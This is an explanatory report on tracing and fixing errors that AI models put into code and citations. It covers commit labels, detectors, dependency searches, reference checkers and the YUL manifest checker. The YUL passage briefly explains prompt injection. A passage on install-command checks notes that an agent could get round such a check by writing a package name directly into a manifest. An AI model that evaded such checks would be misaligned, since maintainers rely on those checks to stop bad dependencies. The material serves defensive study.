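The kernel's maintainers agreed to drop the label at a meeting in Prague on 8 October 2026. By early November, the published guidance had no section on the label. Maintainers still want to know how contributors made a patch, and attendees suggested that contributors explain this in the cover letter, an email that introduces a set of patches. Git does not automatically store that email with the code, so an investigator may have to find it in the mailing list's archive.

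Among other projects, PicoClaw requires every pull request to state whether the code is fully AI-generated, mostly AI-generated or mostly human-written (*AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, 2026). Terraform, a tool for managing cloud services, asks agents to identify themselves in the pull request's title and offers faster processing in return. It is unclear how often contributors comply. Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, says that most open-source projects ban or heavily restrict AI contributions, but gives no figures. A ban may reduce the amount of AI code, but it also gives contributors a reason to hide any AI code they do submit.

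### Session records and signatures

Unlike a label, a session record contains the programmer's requests, the agent's replies and often the files the agent read and the commands it ran. It may show, for example, that an agent opened a flawed file just before writing similar code. It can also include mistakes that the agent corrected before committing, which don't appear in the project's history.

Such records are rare and incomplete. *Between the Commits* (2026) examined the 205 repositories in the SWE-chat collection and found a median of eight recorded sessions per repository, with only one session in 17.6% of them. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) describes a project that linked readable session logs to the matching development tasks. AI-written summaries of the logs were a poor substitute for the full record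 because they shortened or obscured some of the agent's decisions.

A digital signature can show that nobody has changed a record since the holder of a secret key signed it. Some package registries, including npm, can display a signed statement of which repository and commit a package came from, which helps an investigator find the right source code. The statement does not show who wrote that code, and an agent with access to a developer's key could sign as the developer.

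Blake (2026) proposed an optional signed line for the kernel's commits but withdrew it in April 2026. The signature covered the exact contents of the project's files. Kernel developers send patches by email, and by the time a maintainer applies one, other files have often changed, so most signatures would have become invalid.

### What detectors can add

Without a label or a record, investigators may disagree about where code came from and have no way to settle the question. *Agent or Human?* gives the example of a media player pull request that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer rejected it as probably AI-generated. The contributor said that AI had only completed lines as they typed, and the commits had no agent signature.

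The study tested whether software could do better, using 7.8 million commits from 1,226 repositories. Given one agent commit and one human commit, the best detector scored the agent's higher about 86% of the time. But agents had made only 5.9% of the commits, so even a modest error rate produced many false alarms. At most 33.2% of the commits it flagged were known to be by agents. Some of the others may have been unsigned agent commits, which would make the detector more accurate than this figure suggests.

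A flag therefore raises the chance that an agent wrote a commit from about 6% to 33%. This helps in choosing which commits to examine first, but it proves little about any one of them. The detector ranked the pair correctly about 72% of the time when it had only the code change. This figure is more relevant to pasted code, which arrives without its original commit message.

Detectors also become outdated. One detector's score for Copilot fell from 0.83 to 0.61 in ten months, as fewer commits followed a standard template. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. A detector based on word patterns scored 0.524 on Claude Code when it had not been trained on that agent.

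People are not reliable detectors either. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a laboratory study in which 28 developers often failed to recognise AI code. When the researchers told them that AI had written the code, they checked it more and repaired it better, though they found the work more demanding. Labels can therefore help people find errors as well as trace them.

### Finding the copies of a flawed function

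Tracing an error forward to its copies starts with the flawed code or the name of the package that contains it. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a program, usually with their versions. A company that keeps one for each product can quickly find which products contain a flawed package, including private software that outsiders cannot examine. Most tools build the list from manifests, lock files or installed packages, so they miss code that a developer pasted in.

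A dependency graph combines the declarations of many packages, so an investigator can start with the flawed package and follow the links to everything that depends on it. A public graph leaves out private programs and misses packages mentioned only in instructions. The name react-codeshift was in text files, so Eriksen had to search GitHub for it.

Clone search looks for similar code instead of package names. The simplest kind finds identical text. A more flexible kind replaces variable names with a placeholder, so that `path = folder + name` and `target = root + file` both become `X = X + X`. Thousands of harmless lines have this form, so the search has to compare longer passages, and somebody has to check that the matches contain the flaw. The search can still miss an agent's imitation of the flawed code if the agent organised it differently.

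Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of public source code, identifies files by their fingerprints, as World of Code does. It also keeps code after the owner deletes the repository. Fingerprints match only exact copies of whole files, and neither archive includes private code or copies made since it last collected a project's files.

Suppose an agent writes a function that opens files without checking for path traversal, and its owner publishes the function in a package called filebox. A photo website declares filebox as a dependency. The developer of another package, shopkit, pastes the function into a larger file and renames its variables. Fifty programs then declare shopkit as a dependency. (All these projects are invented.)

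| Search | Photo website | shopkit | The 50 programs that use shopkit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBOMs that list filebox | Found, if the website has an SBOM | Missed | Missed |
| Public dependency graph, starting from filebox | Found, if the website's code is public | Missed | Missed |
| Archive search for the original file's fingerprint | Missed, unless its repository includes a copy of filebox | Missed | Missed |
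| Clone search of public code | Missed, unless its repository includes a copy of filebox | Probably found | Missed, unless their repositories include a copy of shopkit |

To find the 50 programs, the investigator must first find shopkit with a clone search and then search for programs that depend on it. A scanner that relies on published warnings will not link those programs to the flaw until somebody issues a separate warning for shopkit.

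Running git blame on shopkit identifies only the developer who pasted the function. A clone search may find an earlier copy in filebox, but that does not prove the developer took it from there, since both copies could come from an older project. Any label naming the agent would be in filebox's history.

### Identifiers and reference checkers

A DOI makes it easier to trace an error in scholarly work to its source and to its copies. It should lead to the cited article, where a reader can compare the title and authors with the reference. Databases can list other papers that cite the same DOI. Crossref, which registers DOIs for publishers, holds records for more than 150 million works and distributes Retraction Watch's list of retracted papers. Software can use this list to warn authors that a source has been retracted. But the list cannot include a paper that never existed, and it does not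 identify papers that repeated a retracted claim without citing the article.

Many references have no DOI, so a checker has to search for the title. *GhostCite* describes a tool called CiteVerifier, which first extracts the title from the reference. It looks for the title among references it has already checked, then in the computer science database DBLP, Google Scholar and a general web search. If it still finds nothing, a language model tries to extract the details again and the search restarts. The tool compares the reference's title with the closest one it finds:

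similarity = 1 − number of single-character edits / length of the longer title

The tool accepts the reference if the similarity score is above 0.9. This allows for small typing errors but can also let a false title through. If a real paper were called "Supervised learning for medical images", the tool would accept a reference to "Unsupervised learning for medical images", because the titles differ by only two letters out of 40 characters, which gives a similarity of 0.95.

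In a calibration test, 0.4% of references to real papers scored 0.9 or lower. The researchers then ran the tool on 2.2 million references from 56,381 papers on AI and computer security. It flagged 2,530, and 16 people spent about a month checking them. They confirmed 739 as invalid. The other 1,791 were 71% of the flags but only 0.08% of all the references, or about one for every 31 papers. An editor could handle that many, even though most flags would be wrong. The number of false references that the tool accepted is unknown, because the researchers checked only flagged references by hand.

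*Testing Our Foundations* shows why software flags so many genuine references. The researchers examined 828 cases in which a reference's authors did not seem to match the publisher's record. In 229, the printed reference was correct and the publisher's database was wrong. Another 188 were acceptable variations. The researchers later checked 464 suspicious references more closely and confirmed only 30 as false, though their strict definition required clear proof of invented details.

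### When most "phantoms" are detector errors

*The 17% Gap* (İlter, 2026) checked 5,514 references from 50 survey papers about AI and classed 939 (17%) as phantoms, but its breakdown suggests that most were not invented.

| Why the check classed the reference as a phantom | Number | Share of all references |
|---|---|---|
| The closest title was 25% to 50% similar | 737 | 13.4% |
| The DOI did not work | 154 | 2.8% |
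| No title was even 25% similar | 48 | 0.9% |

İlter attributes the first group to software that garbled text while reading PDF files, and considers only the last group entirely invented. The same kind of software error probably also cut off the endings of at least 29 of the faulty DOIs. If İlter is right, the rate of invented references is closer to 1% than 17%.

However, İlter sorted the references by similarity score rather than checking each one by hand. An invented title can easily be 30% similar to a real one, so the first group may include some false references. Another 32.3% of the references remained unresolved, partly because databases often omit technical reports and web pages. The audit therefore does not give a reliable rate of false references, but it shows how misleading a detector's first result can be.

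İlter calculates that if each generation of papers loses 17% of good references, fewer than half will remain after four generations (0.83⁴ ≈ 0.47). This calculation doesn't apply to PDF-reading failures, which happen in the auditor's software and so cannot pass to later papers.

### How copied references pass the check

Like the two large audits described earlier, CiteVerifier may accept a nonexistent paper that has a citation-only entry in Google Scholar. Unless it excludes those entries, it will accept the paper because the title matches perfectly. Its web search may also treat a page that lists the false reference as evidence that the paper exists. Once the tool accepts a title, it saves the result and may accept later copies without a new search.

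A safer check would require evidence other than a citation, such as the article itself, a matching DOI record or the journal's table of contents. A reader could check for the article that Williamson did not write by opening the cited issue of the European Educational Research Journal and looking at pages 279 to 296.

### What to record from the start

*Agent or Human?* recommends recording AI's contribution when someone makes the commit, because detectors cannot recover a missing signature. The most useful record would give the tool and model version, the lines it wrote and the person who reviewed them. Projects that squash commits would need to copy this information into the combined commit. Anyone who pastes code could add a link to the exact version they copied, so a later investigator could trace shopkit's function to filebox without guessing.

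Showing that an agent imitated existing code also requires a list of the files it read. Sun and colleagues could demonstrate imitation because they controlled the surrounding code, but nobody can rerun an ordinary session under the same conditions once the project and the model have changed. Authors could note where they found each reference (in a database, another paper or a chatbot's answer) and whether they opened the cited work. A finished reference list doesn't include this information, and the author may not remember it a year later.

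Full session logs can contain passwords or confidential requests, so projects cannot always publish them. A project could instead keep its logs private and publish a dated fingerprint of each one. In a later dispute, an investigator with access to a log could use its fingerprint to check that nobody had altered the log since that date.

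## Blocking errors before reuse and repairing them afterwards

An error is easiest to remove before anyone has reused it, because there is only one copy to change. After that, somebody has to keep the error out of new work and repair the existing copies.

### Scanning new code

A security scanner can check code as soon as an AI model writes it, and the model can then try to fix what the scanner finds. Surikov (2026), in *Securing AI-Generated Code*, tested this with four Claude models. Each wrote Python programs for 26 requests that invite common flaws, such as path traversal, and repeated the set ten times under each of two conditions. In the first, an AI reviewer examined the code, and the model that wrote it received the reviewer's findings with advice on fixing each type of flaw. In the second, the model also received findings from two scanners, CodeQL and Bandit. The scanners then checked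 the repaired code.

| Model | Scanner findings per program before repair | Change with AI review | Change with AI review and scanner findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 2.03 | −49% | −69% |
| Sonnet 5 | 1.44 | −54% | −56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1.09 | −39% | −56% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.82 | −9% | −29% |
| All four | 1.34 | −42% | −57% |

Depending on the model and condition, 15% to 22% of the repairs introduced a type of flaw that the scanners had not found in the original. By the paper's counts, these new findings were nearly half of all findings left under the second condition (278 of about 600). They also help explain why Opus 4.8 improved so little. Under the first condition, its repairs removed roughly 85 findings and added 67.

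The 57% reduction is probably an overestimate, because the models had seen reports from the same scanners that later graded their repairs. A flaw that neither scanner recognises would not count before or after the repair. Surikov's measures also do not show whether the repaired programs still worked, so a model could have removed flaws by deleting the features that contained them.

The method requires two more model calls and a second scan for each program. Adding a security reminder to the request, as in the ETH Zurich experiment, takes much less computation, but agents that received one still imitated insecure code.

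### Looking up package names

A program can check package names without relying on a model's judgement by looking up each name in the registry and rejecting any that is missing. This takes one query per name. Giving the model relevant documents before it answers is less dependable. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Sharma and colleagues) found that supplying documents reduced invented names in only 18 of 32 combinations of model and programming language.

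A registry lookup cannot catch a wrong package name that somebody has registered, such as tabula or, since January 2026, react-codeshift. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* tested a broader check that also rejects misspelled names and versions with known vulnerabilities. The check stopped 10 of 11 attacks, but it examines only installation commands, so an agent could avoid it by writing the name directly into a manifest.

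Registries and package managers can also limit the damage from a wrong name. Many npm packages include scripts that run during installation, and malware can use such scripts to run immediately. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) announced that npm would stop running these scripts unless a project allows them. This took effect on 8 July 2026, according to Robert, a blogger who checked the release dates in the registry. The change does not stop malware in a package's ordinary code, which runs when a program uses the package. It also would not have made the react-codeshift instruction safe, because npx is meant to run the package it downloads.

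### Citations that a program fills in

Academic search tools such as Elicit, Consensus and Undermind rarely produce nonexistent references. Tay describes a way to achieve this and thinks several of these tools use something similar:

1. The tool searches a database of papers and gives each result a label, such as R1 or R2.
2. The model reads the results and writes an answer, putting only a label after each claim.
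3. An ordinary program checks that each label belongs to one of the results. If there were eight results and the model wrote R9, the program rejects the answer and the model tries again.
4. The program replaces each label with the authors, title, journal and year from the database.

The model never writes the details of a reference, so it cannot combine Williamson, Piattoeva and a plausible journal into a new article.

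Tay tested 50 references from Consensus and 50 from Undermind. A reference checker matched 93 to real works, although 14 of those had small errors such as a wrong year. Tay looked up the other seven by hand and found they all existed too. The test is too small to rule out a low rate of invented references. If the true rate were 3%, a sample of 100 would still contain none about one time in 20. However, a study and a master's thesis from 2024 also found almost no invented references from Elicit or SciSpace, another academic tool. By contrast, Naddaf and Quill describe an experiment in which GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model, wrote literature reviews and invented nearly 20% of the 176 references.

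The program's check shows only that the search returned the cited paper. Suppose R1 is a study in which a drug relieved pain in mice, and the model writes, "The drug relieves pain in patients (R1)." The label is valid, so the program accepts the sentence and attaches R1's correct reference to a claim that R1 doesn't support. It would also accept a claim that the model took from R2 but mislabeled as R1. If the model writes a claim from memory and gives no label, the program has nothing to check.

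Catching these mistakes requires comparing each claim with the text of the cited paper. A tool called SemanticCite does this and classifies each claim as supported, partially supported, unsupported or uncertain. Tay does not consider any such method foolproof.

The database can also contain errors. If it includes an AI-generated paper, the program is as likely to cite it as any other paper. Tay explains in the earlier article on ghost references that the method works best with a limited, well-kept collection, not with the whole web.

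### Checks and penalties at submission

Authors can still submit references from other sources, so some conferences and publishers check references when manuscripts are submitted. The company GPTZero screened more than 700,000 references in submissions to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, a major machine-learning conference. It flagged 9,000 of them, in about 1,000 manuscripts, for people to check. The organisers told Naddaf and Quill that they rejected every manuscript found to contain an invented reference, but would not say how many. The publisher Frontiers flags about 5% of its submissions for possible problems with references, though some turn out to be fine.

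The consequences for authors vary:

| Publisher, journal or site | Response to an invented reference in a submission |
|---|---|
| Springer Nature | Withdraws the submission |
| Sage and Taylor & Francis | May reject it, or ask for a revision if the conclusions are unaffected and there is no sign of wider misconduct |
| Wiley | May ask the author to clarify minor issues |
| *Review of International Political Economy* | Rejects it and does not let the authors resubmit it |
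| arXiv | May suspend the authors for a year |

Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced the year-long suspension on X in May 2026. 404 Media reports that it applies only when there is "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors did not check a language model's output, such as invented references or chatbot comments left in the text. Authors were already responsible for everything in their papers, so arXiv is enforcing an existing rule more strictly.

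arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, gave more details to CERN Courier (2026). arXiv finds suspect papers with a detection program and through complaints from readers. It normally holds all co-authors responsible, provided they agreed to be listed. For a collaboration of thousands, it would leave the main penalty to the collaboration. After the year, authors can ask to return. Tay's account says that any later paper must first pass peer review elsewhere, but Sigurðsson describes this as a condition in some cases, which typically ends after three such papers.

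It is too early to tell whether the threat of suspension has reduced false references. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed the policy but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale. Sigurðsson says that detection tools soon go out of date as AI systems change and authors adapt.

arXiv's staff and volunteers are also short of time. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that the site received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, nearly twice as many as two years earlier, and that these generated almost 9,000 support requests. On 1 October, arXiv limited each author to two new papers a month while it improves its moderation. The total still rose to about 42,000 that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep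 rising despite author cap* (2026). A limit on each author does not stop growth in the number of authors.

Screening and suspensions can keep false references out of new papers, but do not remove them from papers that are already public.

### Pinned versions and waiting periods

Pinning a package to an exact version keeps out any malicious release that an attacker publishes later, but it also keeps out later fixes.

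A waiting period is a compromise in which a tool ignores each new release until it has been public for a set time. *Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) compares waiting-period settings across many tools.

| Tool | Waiting period | On by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Dependabot | 3 days, except for security updates | Yes |
| pnpm, an alternative to npm | 24 hours | Yes, since April 2026 |
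| npm | Chosen by the user | No |
| Snyk's automatic upgrades | 21 days | Yes, and users cannot change it |
| Extensions for Visual Studio Code | 2 hours for automatic updates | Yes |

The main evidence for waiting to install new releases is William Woodruff's examination of ten attacks in which criminals published malicious ones. In eight, the attackers' opportunity lasted less than a week, so a seven-day delay would have protected most users. Ten cases are a small sample, and the delay helps only if somebody finds the malware in time. If nearly everyone waits, finding it is mainly left to security companies that inspect new releases.

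Few projects turned on Dependabot's waiting period when it was off by default. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot and found that 135 of them (9%) adopted a waiting period between July 2025 and April 2026, most often of seven days. Of the 75 adoptions made purely for security, 43 followed a warning from a tool that checks project settings. Dependabot's new default should reach many more projects than such warnings did.

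Waiting periods still have gaps. Nesbitt found no plans for one in Maven. For GitHub Actions, Dependabot counts from the date of the code, not the date of its release, so a release from yesterday can pass if its code is 100 days old.

Waiting also does little to catch accidental errors, whether a person or an AI model made them. People often notice malware within days, but half of the npm vulnerabilities that Robinson and colleagues studied took more than 59 months to fix. Very few of those would have come to light during a week's delay.

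### YUL

YUL, the system that Sharma and colleagues built, addresses the opposite problem of agents choosing old package versions from memory. It runs alongside a coding agent and checks each manifest before the agent can save it. If an entry rules out a package's latest stable release, or names a package that does not exist, YUL blocks the change and reports the problem to the agent. The agent then revises the manifest, and YUL checks it again. YUL also checks versions that an agent specifies in an installation command.

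In one example, an agent tries to save a Python manifest with three entries. The manifest pins numpy to version 1.26.4, although the latest is 2.5.4, and limits pandas to versions below 3, although the latest is 3.0.6. The third entry names a package, numpyfast, that does not exist. YUL returns the current versions of numpy and pandas, along with an instruction to replace numpyfast with a real package.

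The researchers gave two agents the 60 tasks described earlier, three times with YUL and three times without. The table leaves out runs in which the agent did not declare the expected package.

| | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Without YUL, runs with a stale version | 42 of 146 (29%) | 54 of 139 (39%) |
| With YUL, runs in which the agent tried to use a stale version | 42 of 144 (29%) | 54 of 148 (36%) |
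| Of these, runs that ended on the latest release | 39 (93%) | 52 (96%) |

The first two rows come from separate runs, so their matching counts of stale versions are a coincidence. The agents tried to use stale versions about as often with YUL as without it, which shows that the improvement came from blocking those versions. GitHub Actions accounted for 58 of the 96 attempts, and YUL corrected 56 of those.

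YUL failed in five runs. Claude twice put a stale version in a part of a Rust manifest that YUL does not read. In another run, Claude kept an old version for compatibility, which may have been the right choice. In the other two, DeepSeek rejected YUL's advice. In 11 runs, DeepSeek's reasoning considered whether YUL's message was a prompt injection, a malicious instruction hidden in text that an agent reads. YUL recommended versions released after DeepSeek's training, and in one run the model concluded that version 7 of a component did not exist. Claude did not have this problem, probably because the software that runs it includes an instruction to treat such messages as coming from the user.

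Sharma and colleagues measured whether agents used the latest release, not how many vulnerabilities this avoided, so some of the corrected versions may have had no security benefit. In GitHub Actions, the agents replaced a general version number, such as version 4, with the identifier of one exact commit. Nobody can secretly change what that identifier refers to, but the project will not receive later fixes until somebody updates the identifier.

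In a single demonstration, YUL also blocked a nonexistent Java package that the researchers had told Claude to add without checking the registry. YUL does not check transitive dependencies or versions already in a project, and it cannot fully read manifests that are programs, such as Python's setup.py. It would probably not have stopped the react-codeshift instruction, since npx can run a package without adding it to a manifest.

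### The newest release or an older one?

YUL and a waiting period can conflict. If a package's author publishes a new version this morning, YUL will require it, but pnpm won't install it until tomorrow. A waiting period can also delay a security fix, and npm's release notes list a new warning for this situation.

For most fixes, a short wait should do little harm. Hasan and colleagues found that about 82% of Maven vulnerabilities had a corrected release before they appeared in the US government's vulnerability database. In Robinson and colleagues' npm data, the median fix came 19 days before the public warning, so a project that waited a week would typically still have the fix 12 days ahead. For Maven projects with Dependabot, an extra week would raise the median delay to 17 days, still far below the 111 days for projects without it.

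Waiting to update is riskier for the other 18% of vulnerabilities, which became public before a fix was released. For high-severity vulnerabilities in this group, the median time to a fix was around two months. Attackers could have known about the vulnerability throughout that time, so projects should install the fix as soon as it appears. Dependabot skips its waiting period for security updates. Hex, the package manager for Elixir, does the same if the version in use has a published warning.

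These exemptions work only if somebody has identified the release as a security fix. In Hasan and colleagues' study, 43% of the fixes gave no public sign that they concerned a vulnerability. Maintainers leave this out to avoid alerting attackers, but developers and their tools then cannot identify urgent updates until the official warning is published.

A reasonable rule would be to use the newest release that is at least a week old, unless a newer one fixes a published vulnerability. A system like YUL could enforce this by looking for that release instead of the latest one, but Sharma and colleagues did not test the rule.

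### Patches, warnings and removals

After someone discovers a flaw in a package, the maintainers can release a patch and publish a warning. Among Maven projects known to have adopted a patch, the median delay was 86 days, and most received the patch through routine maintenance.

Automatic updates are the easiest way to speed up the adoption of fixes, but many projects do not use them fully. Hasan and colleagues found that 78% of downstream projects had used Dependabot at some point. But Dependabot was set to propose routine updates in only 8.5% of the cases where a project adopted a fix, measured at the time of adoption. The main drawback of routine updates is that somebody has to review them, and they sometimes break a program.

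Maintainers with little time can concentrate on the most widely used packages. The top 10% of vulnerabilities accounted for 72% of the cases in which a Maven project depended on a vulnerable version.

A registry can remove a malicious release, or quarantine the package by blocking installations while staff investigate. This can happen within hours, as it did with the malicious Nx releases, which were available for less than six. Removal protects people who have not yet installed the package, but it does not clean computers that already have it.

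Removing a package is less suitable when the flaw is accidental, because programs that need the package would no longer install. Authors can cause the same problem by withdrawing a release, which npm allows for 72 hours after publication. Tanaka and colleagues explain that the update tool Renovate introduced a waiting period in 2019 because of such withdrawals.

None of these measures reaches pasted code, which component inventories usually miss too.

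### Corrections and retractions

Journals can correct a published paper or retract it. The International Dental Journal corrected the false reference to Cabanac's work about two months after he reported it on PubPeer, a site where readers comment on published research.

Chris Graf, Springer Nature's director of research integrity, told Naddaf and Quill that the publisher corrects a paper if the authors can document how the error happened and show that the rest of the paper is reliable. More often, he said, false references are a sign of broader problems with the content. Tay describes a machine-learning book that Springer Nature retracted because the publisher could not verify 25 of the 46 references, and an article retracted after reports that 12 of its 14 references did not exist.

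Publishers still rarely take such action, and had not acted on 98.4% of the affected papers in Topaz and colleagues' audit. They can also be slow. The journal that published the bixonimania article retracted it after 16 months. Investigating a paper takes editors' time, and a retraction can harm authors who made an honest mistake, so some delay is reasonable.

Researchers often keep citing a paper after it is retracted. In the study that Nair cites, only about 5% of those citations acknowledged the retraction. The rest did not necessarily rely on the paper's faulty findings, but readers could not have learned of the retraction from them.

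Retracting a paper does not remove its false references from other papers. If three other papers copied an invented reference from it, each needs its own correction. A warning that names only the retracted paper will not help a reader who finds the invented reference in one of the other three. Journals could list the false references in the retraction notice so that other editors can search for them.

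### Repairing copies with AI

AI makes it much easier to write a separate patch for every faulty copy, but someone still has to read and accept each patch. Most of Akhoundali and colleagues' reports came with patches written by GPT-4, but only 14% of the reports led to fixes.

Dependabot and similar tools, which open automated pull requests to update dependencies, have faced this problem for years. Tanaka and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which projects that received such requests updated their dependencies 1.6 times as often as other projects but accepted only about a third of the requests. Developers worried that updates would break their programs and often found it hard to tell what an update would change. A patch to a project's own code can be harder to review than a change to a dependency's version number.

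Suppose an AI system sends out 1,000 patches, each takes half an hour to review, and maintainers accept a third. Reviewing them would take 500 hours and produce about 330 repairs. If 18% of those (roughly the average in Surikov's second condition) added a new flaw, about 60 would need another repair. These numbers are illustrative, since Surikov tested short programs and counted scanner findings, some of which may be false alarms. Newer models may also do better.

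AI reviewers could take on some of this work, but the best one in the Django test caught only 55% of the wrong changes. Maintainers also have to spend time on false reports.

The evidence suggests that most maintainers could not handle a large number of unsolicited patches but can handle a few well-supported ones. When Reid, Rahkema and Walden wrote to popular projects that published a security contact, half of the projects had fixed the flaw a month later. People who use AI to find flaws could therefore start with widely used projects, confirm that each flaw is exploitable, and test each patch before sending it. Owners can also use AI to check their own code, which avoids sending reports to strangers.

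Abandoned projects are harder to repair because there is probably nobody to accept a patch. Nearly all the projects that still contained the Heartbleed flaw were abandoned.
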